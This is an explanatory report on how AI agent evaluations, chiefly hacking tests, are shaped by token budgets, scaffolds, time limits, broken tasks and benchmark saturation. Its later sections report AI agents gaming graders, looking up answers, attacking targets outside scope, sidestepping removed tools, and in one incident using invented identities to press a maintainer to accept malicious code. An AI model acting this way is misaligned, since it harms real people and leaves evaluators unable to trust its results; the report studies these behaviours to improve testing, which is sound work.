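An evaluator can use a large token budget *serially*, on one long attempt, or *in parallel*, on several shorter ones. A long attempt gives the agent room to explore, notice a mistake and go back, while several attempts give it more chances to start well. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

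Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. An attacker who needs to get in only once would care more about the 83% than the 30%.

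Splitting a token budget across several attempts works only if each attempt still gets enough tokens to finish the task. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts with 3 million tokens each would use the same 30 million and would probably all fail.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five benchmarks outside hacking. They divided each benchmark's full token budget among up to ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions, success rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% with ten short ones. On the three benchmarks where the agent works step by step with tools, as it does in hacking, the gain was only three to six points and appeared only near the top of the budget range. The newest models gained the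 least from multiple attempts.

At still larger token budgets, long runs may lose their advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving, but eventually each tenfold increase in tokens helped a long run less than it would have helped repeated fresh attempts. That point varied with the system and the task.

Two evaluators with the same budget can therefore get different scores from the same model, and readers often cannot find out why. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources of published results on their five main benchmarks. Of those sources, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not give the number of answers the model could submit.

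### From human hours to tokens

AISI explains the steady rise of the curves by a relationship between human time and tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person needs. The result was a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)^a

with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes people twice as long costs an agent twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it costs about 1.6 times as many. Each increase in the budget therefore brings another batch of longer tasks within reach, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

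AISI also gives round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These rise faster than the exponent implies. Token use should rise at most 60-fold between a one-minute task and a one-hour task, but going from thousands to millions is closer to a thousandfold rise, so the numbers are very rough guides at best.

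When the token budget was multiplied by 20, the frontier horizon grew sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon grew sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These gains are much smaller than they would be if tokens were the only obstacle. In that case, the length of the longest task that fits in the budget would grow by a factor of 20^(1/a), which is 20 if the exponent a is 1 and about 72 if it is 0.7.

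Much of the gap probably arises because the law describes the success that used the fewest tokens, by any model. For an 80% horizon, a particular model has to succeed in four attempts out of five. Its typical attempt uses more tokens than the luckiest one, and some attempts fail for reasons that more tokens can't fix, because the model lacks a skill or has made a mistake it can't undo.

The fitted exponent may also be too low. The fit uses the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, so it omits tasks that no model solved, including those that need the most tokens. Errors in the human times also tend to lower the fitted exponent. If the exponent were about 1.5, raising the token limit 20-fold would give the sevenfold gain that AISI measured, even if nothing but tokens limited the models.

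The 14-hour figure is an uncertain extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledged in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite takes people 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. The two-hour figure is odd too, because Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI may have taken that figure from a trend line that Mythos Preview had already passed, or the best models may fail on a fair number of shorter tasks. Either way, the sevenfold gain is only approximate.

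### What an attacker would pay

Cost is a weak reason to think that a test with a budget of 50 million tokens overstates the present danger. The average attempt in AISI's March experiment cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Even an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A test with an enormous budget could overstate the danger, since an attacker may be unwilling to pay for so many tokens.

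The objection is stronger when most attempts fail. Irregular responds by calculating the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a $2 attempt succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs $100. If a $10 attempt succeeds 25% of the time, the cost per success falls to $40, but if a $20 attempt succeeds 28% of the time, it rises to about $71. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks also fell at first and then rose, because the extra tokens increasingly went to attempts that had already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what a criminal with limited money would do, but too low for estimating what a state could do.

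Prices also fall, and a safety decision has to hold beyond the month it is made. In July, AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both are *open-weight* models, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't recall them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheaper of the two, got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. But GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 had, at roughly half the price and less than seven months later.

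More tokens hardly help on some tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that McFadyen and colleagues ran without tools, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points out of 100. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. If so, the hacking results are a poor guide to tests of written advice. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator who tests only the newest model, even with a very large budget, could miss something an older model can do.

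AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are token budgets large enough that a model's reach has stopped rising. An evaluator has to go past the minimum to see that the curve has flattened, so AISI is also working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. The minimum will probably need revising as models learn to use more tokens. A curve can flatten for more than one reason. On The Last Ones, the curves of both Sonnet 4.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 lacked the ability to go further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

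### Tests that are too easy

AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its horizon estimates mainly because, without it, the best models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The cap lowers the scores enough for AISI to tell the models apart. But a score that is low only because of the cap partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens, which matters less to an attacker who can pay for more.

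Public hacking tests were in a similar state. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated". Slater is not a neutral judge, because his company builds such agents. But the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), also judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated two well-known tests, Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and CyberGym, which has 1,507 past software flaws. About 5% of CyberGym's flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, so 95% may be the highest score a model can reach.

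Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks of many kinds. They took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and calculated

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. AISI's suite is private, and the best models still became too capable for it.

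The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. An imaginary benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93% would have an index of 0.93 with the square root and 0.24 without it, which moves it from "very high" saturation to "low". When they checked the effect of this choice, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks was much the same. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

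Akhtar and colleagues call it *stagnation* when top models cluster well below the highest possible score. Their index cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it depends mainly on the gap between the models' scores. A tight token cap could cause stagnation, as in the invented hacking test on which even a far more skilled model scores about 20%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI models had stopped getting better at hacking.

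AISI has responded to saturation by building harder ranges. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Shanklin (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

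GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The success rate on Zero Energy can still distinguish the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but not from each other.

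### Mythos Preview in tests and in practice

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

To measure how well models exploit known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI gives two reasons why people had thought the models were equal. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the benchmarks were so close to saturation that they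 could hardly show a difference. The difference was visible on newer tests that were further from saturation, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding unknown flaws, so Epoch AI used records of real ones. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. But the project also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. This is the token-budget problem on a much larger scale, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

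Reports from users were mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is an extreme case because many people had already searched it for flaws, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools to do the same. Still, its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

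Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear. The practical gain in finding flaws may come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which saves a good deal of work for the people who check them. To measure any advantage on a fixed budget, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget, preferably at several budget levels.

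## Scaffolds and tool interfaces: one model, several scores

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks with the same token budget and get different scores if their scaffolds differ, because the scaffold determines most of what the agent reads and what actions it can take.

### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't run a command, and it remembers nothing between calls unless the earlier text comes back to it in the next prompt. A scaffold takes care of both by repeating these steps:

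1. It builds a prompt from the instructions, the task, descriptions of the tools and the record of the run so far.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command".
3. It passes the tool call to the test machine.
4. It adds the machine's output to the record, often cutting long outputs short.
5. It trims the record if it has grown too long for the model to take in at once, by deleting or summarising older parts.
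6. It stops the run if the agent has submitted an answer or given up, or if the run has reached a limit on tokens, time or turns. Otherwise it starts again.

An agent can fail a task at any of these steps. Unclear tool descriptions lead to malformed calls. A shortened output may omit the line containing a password. If the scaffold deletes old results, the agent may repeat a failed attack, and if it deletes nothing, the run may crash when the record exceeds the model's context limit. A scaffold can also improve results, for instance by having a second copy of the model check an answer before the agent submits it.

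*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and finds that they implement these steps very differently. ("Harness" is a common name for a scaffold.) Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of Python. It has one tool, which runs commands, and does no trimming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

Barbaste and colleagues, who ran no benchmarks, cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues on which scaffold components matter. Lin's team started with a scaffold that had only a command line and used a program to improve it automatically. The resulting agent solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The improvement came from changes to the tools, the long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. Changing only the standing instructions did not help.

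Even the seemingly trivial step 3 can change how models rank. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested four models on 135 chains of tool calls, using six ways of delivering the calls. Two of these passed commands through PowerShell, a Windows command line in which characters such as quotation marks and ampersands have special meanings, so a correct command could arrive changed. Scores on these two routes fell as low as 2 of the 135 chains. Qwen2.5-72B led Hermes-3 by 29 chains when the calls went through directly but trailed it by 2 on one of the PowerShell routes. In records of real use, agents recovered from 162 of 306 such failures by retrying, taking 2 to 8 steps each time.

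### When the scaffold changes the question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models 2,617 questions in each of four configurations and collected 62,808 responses. The questions came from four safety benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

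The model answered the question directly in one configuration and used a scaffold in the other three. In *ReAct*, the standard loop, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools. The second scaffold had a critic, another copy of the model, review each answer. The third, *map-reduce*, split the question into parts, sent each part to the model separately and combined the answers. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the responses. Most of those he excluded were 2,000 responses that turned out to have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

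Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct answers, a margin Gringras had fixed in advance.

The score dropped because map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, which made up most of the test. The model then answered an open-ended question, and the last step had to convert its answer into a choice of A, B or C. Gringras reports in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of the study's first version, that putting the options back recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

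Even without map-reduce, asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple-choice moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so the difference reflects the scoring as well as the wording. Gringras calculates that a common scoring shortcut, detecting refusals by keywords, would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

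Averaging also hides opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These benchmarks measure how models behave in conversation, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model can hack a network or help make a weapon. The study is also a weak test of agent loops. Of 14,441 ReAct runs with a usable record, only 3,517 included a tool call. In the rest, the scaffold called the model once and stopped, so it had little chance to affect the outcome. Gringras finds that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, but the scaffold's share would probably be higher for tasks that an agent can't do without tools.

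### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, do need tools. Agents have to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans the work, does it, and reviews the progress. In the third, planner-then-executor, it writes a complete plan before using any tools.

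The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The last column is included because of a fault during the experiment. Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that its own software library could not read, and the request failed. This happened mostly with the two planning scaffolds. Opus's gap between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater is 28 points if the affected runs are left out and 14 if they are counted as failures. The fault arose when agents fetched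 web pages, so it may have affected harder questions more often. If so, the true gap is between these two figures.

Part of the gap may also come from the tools. Starace used ReAct unmodified from a standard package, where it has a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Those two had identical tools, and Opus benefits almost equally from both in Starace's statistical model. The experiment therefore can't separate the advantage of planning from that of different tools.

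Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held for the easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable model had the largest gap between scaffolds. A scaffold that suits one model can be a poor choice for another. Planner-then-executor produced the best result on the harder questions, 86% with Gemini, but only 22.6% on the easier questions with Haiku.

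### A new interface under an old test

Evaluators usually access a model through its provider's API. The provider can change the API, or the evaluators can update the software that connects to it, without anyone changing the test.

Many models write out their reasoning before they make a tool call, and some interfaces now let the scaffold send this text back with the tool's output. If the scaffold drops it, the model's context contains the command but not the reason for it. The model then has to work out the reason again, which uses tokens and may lead to a different plan. A scaffold written before the feature existed may drop the reasoning without any error message. Starace's experiment can't measure this effect because it ran with reasoning off.

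Starace had planned to turn reasoning on, but the cost looked unpredictable in pilot runs, so the final runs left the option unset. In Inspect, the testing framework, that option defaults to "off". If a later version changed the default to "on", the same script would produce different scores. Settings with the same name can also mean different things. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which compares how well twelve agents make programs run faster, ran two agents at "max" reasoning effort and ten at "high", and warns that this setting does not equalize computing across providers.

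Tools built into a provider's interface can also make it harder to test models with the same tools. Starace's version of Inspect could not combine Google's search tool with other tools, so Starace had to patch it to give Gemini the same set as the other models. An evaluator who built a substitute search tool instead would have tested Gemini in a different setup.

Trimming caused a further inconsistency. Some runs exceeded the 200,000-token context windows of Haiku and Sonnet. Starace set the scaffold to delete the oldest tool results first, but only for reruns of the failed cases, so runs of the same model in the same scaffold followed two different rules.

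Sometimes a lower score is entirely the provider's fault. In 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's responses. An evaluation run while they were affecting Claude would have recorded a lower score for the same model, and the evaluator would have found nothing in their own files to explain it.

### Time limits, memory and broken tasks

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent completes from a command line, such as compiling a program or training a small model. Each task has time and memory limits, and several groups have measured the effects of changing these limits.

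Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, and scores differed by 6 points between the largest and smallest allocations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they previously could not. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the limits on memory and agent time raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that kept running out of time. The clock also runs while an agent waits for the provider's servers, so busy servers can lower a model's score.

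*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that time limits explain much of what looks like a scaffold effect. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, a simpler one. The gap closed when the time limit was made 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. At the standard limit, over half of all failed attempts ran out of time, with the share ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

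Published scores often mix such settings. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) multiplied Terminal-Bench's time limits by 12, up to 12 hours. On another coding benchmark, it used Claude Code for some models and the OpenHands scaffold for others. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent because the agent can make a large difference to the score.

The tasks can also break. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its developers had reviewed it extensively before release. Twelve of these tasks depended on software packages or websites that had since changed. In others, the grading program rejected valid solutions. After repairs, mainly to the grading, success rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Agents' overall scores moved by up to 12 points, but their ranking stayed much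 the same. The defects would therefore have had little effect on a comparison of agents, but they could have put an agent on the wrong side of a fixed threshold, such as 50%.

Terminal-Bench has since changed its time limits, and version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task. The best models now rarely run out of time. The version numbering has also changed. When the first digit changes, old agents need to be run again. When the second changes, their old runs need regrading, and when the third changes, the old scores still stand.

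### What the national institutes tested together

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same school mathematics questions and got different scores. According to Gringras's post on the scaffolding study, the institutes traced the discrepancy to token limits and to differences in how they extracted answers from the model's output.

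*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes a later exercise on agents, in which nine national and European bodies took part. For the hacking part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They started from a common setup with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied the prompt, the tools, the token budget or the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is.

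Most of these changes did little. Neither the new prompts nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect. Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but did not hurt Model F. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models.) Doubling the token budget hardly helped either model, though much larger budgets did help the newer models that AISI tested later.

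The tool experiment was mild, however, because the institutes took Python or the command line off the agent's list of tools but left both programs installed on the machine. The agents soon learned to start one from inside the other. Because of this workaround, removing the Python tool increased token use on Intercode 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a tighter token budget could have turned a small effect into a large one.

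Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, the machine could not download a file from the internet, and both models failed all ten times. Anyone who saw only the scores would have mistaken those ten failures for a reproducible lack of skill.

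The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in nine languages. When the user was harmless but a file contained malicious instructions, both models did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspects this was because the models were less able to follow instructions in Farsi, and found that tools failed more often in Farsi. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

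The exercise showed that several institutes can share a setup, and that a few modest variations in it barely changed the average score for these two models. It did not show whether separate teams, each trying to get the best performance from a model, would reach the same result. The institutes divided the variations among themselves, and their main statistical model had no term for which institute ran a test.

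### Do better models need less of a scaffold?

The best evidence that scaffolds are losing importance comes from coding. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of scaffolds a thousand times larger, though Barbaste and colleagues caution that the scores come from different models and dates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two recent models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of only 0 to 8 points within a model. Some of that difference is probably chance, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

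But Vats and Golev also found that the scaffolds differed by up to a factor of 40 in the tokens they used per solved task. This fits the timing results of Buchanan and colleagues. With enough time and tokens, a capable model can reach the answer by a longer route in a clumsy scaffold, but under a tight limit this inefficiency lowers the score. An evaluator arguing that the scaffold hardly matters therefore has to show that the limits were generous.

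The argument also doesn't carry over easily from coding to other work, because developers train their models heavily on coding and most coding needs only a command line. On GAIA's harder questions, the scaffold and its tools changed Opus 4.7's score by at least 14 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6, though both were among the most capable models of their time. METR's change of testing software had a similar but smaller effect, changing scores little on average but significantly for two of five models.

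An average across models does little to help someone decide whether one particular model is dangerous. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. Even if the second scaffold scores no higher, an attacker may have another one that does.

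## Agents that pass a test by a shortcut

A new tool can help an agent do a task or let it avoid doing the task. In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking puzzles, each built around one software flaw, an agent without internet access passes 40, all by exploiting the flaw. A year later, a newer agent with internet access also passes 40, but it exploits the flaw in only 25 and finds the answers to the other 15 online. Both results would probably repeat if the testers ran them again, but the second measures web search as well as skill at exploiting flaws.

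CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for cases like this and reported the results in November 2025. It uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates, and *grader gaming* for cases where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On Cybench's 40 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded three times with the help of an answer or walkthrough from the internet, and o3 did so once. On 498 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a later version of the code in which the problem was already fixed, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the software.

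These numbers are small, but with one attempt per task, a single such success would add 2.5 points to a Cybench score. They also depend on the model. CAISI found no older or weaker model that had solved a Cybench task this way. Internet access did not affect the scores of earlier models but began to matter once models could use it, so an unchanged setup can come to measure something else.

### How often agents try

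CAISI found that agents attempted shortcuts much more often than they succeeded at them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measured how often models make such attempts in AISI's hacking tests. It defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow, through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Cheating in this sense need not involve an intent to deceive.

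AISI had another language model read the full record of each run and mark any attempt to cheat. All five tested models tried to cheat, though AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
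| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The rates are lower bounds, because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. They also don't show how much shortcuts raised any model's score. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no published result includes a successful shortcut, though they may not have recognised every shortcut.

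AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. If so, a developer could change a model's score on a hacking test by changing how readily it takes shortcuts, without changing its hacking skill.

The wording of the rules matters too. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a test OpenAI built itself, Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's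 test would have thought that Astra never attacked unauthorised targets.

CAISI found that some of its own rules were unclear. For example, it had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that a test with ambiguous rules may partly measure how willing each model is to exploit the ambiguity. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. These limits make the tests less realistic, since real attackers have the whole internet, and a rule that forbids a legitimate method makes the model look weaker than it is.

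### One set of runs, three time horizons

Evaluators who find shortcuts must decide how to score them. The choice makes little difference for most models, but it mattered so much for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) could not produce a time horizon it trusted. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, and calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

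| Runs with a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January.

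A simple case shows what each rule assumes. Let a be the share of runs that an agent passes as intended and c the share it passes by a shortcut. The three rules give

a, a / (1 − c) and a + c

If an agent passes 40% of runs properly and another 20% by a shortcut, its score is 40% when shortcuts count as failures, 50% when those runs are left out, and 60% when they count as passes. If the testers had closed off the shortcut, the agent would have passed some of the affected runs properly and failed the rest, so its score would have been between 40% and 60%. Counting shortcuts as failures assumes that it would have passed none of them. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the other runs, which is too generous if agents mostly take shortcuts on tasks they find too hard. Leaving them out also discards data where it is scarcest. In METR's case, this left no results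 for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

METR's usual rule suits someone who wants to know what a model has been shown to do, but it gives the low end of the range, and a safety decision needs the high end. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had published four months earlier.

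METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed very little to it.

### Disqualified runs

Some shortcuts exist only because the task is a test. Outside a competition, nobody has posted the answer to a break-in on the internet, so an agent that finds a Cybench answer there has shown little that would help an attacker. Other shortcuts would work just as well in a real attack. CVE-Bench asks an agent to cause some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding, by exploiting a specified flaw. CAISI found several models that caused the effect without using the flaw. They had failed to show the intended skill, but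 an attacker who wanted the server to go down would not care which flaw did it. (In the case that CAISI describes, the method was crude enough that it says little about danger either.)

A much more serious case occurred in AISI's tests in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

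Neither the score on a cyber range nor a rule that discards any rule-breaking run would record an attempt to deceive a stranger into accepting malicious code. That ability is arguably more worrying than the one the range was built to measure. The Decoder connects AISI's findings with an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark. Strict scoring would also count that incident as a failed test.

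The figure of 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often these models behave like this. In some of the runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Rerunning the test from a clean start might give a very different number.

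Incidents like these have affected a formal risk assessment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests, not the number of tasks they had passed.

### Reading the transcripts

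Evaluators find these shortcuts by reading transcripts, the logs of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. METR searches its transcripts with language models and keywords, and staff also flag suspicious runs by hand. Several people then check each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. A run that isn't flagged keeps its automatic score.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it also uses language models as reviewers. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, then narrowed their instructions after checking the results by hand. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task, since in a hacking test it is often hard to tell an odd but legitimate route from a forbidden one. CAISI also combines several reviewers' verdicts because each reviewer sometimes makes mistakes.

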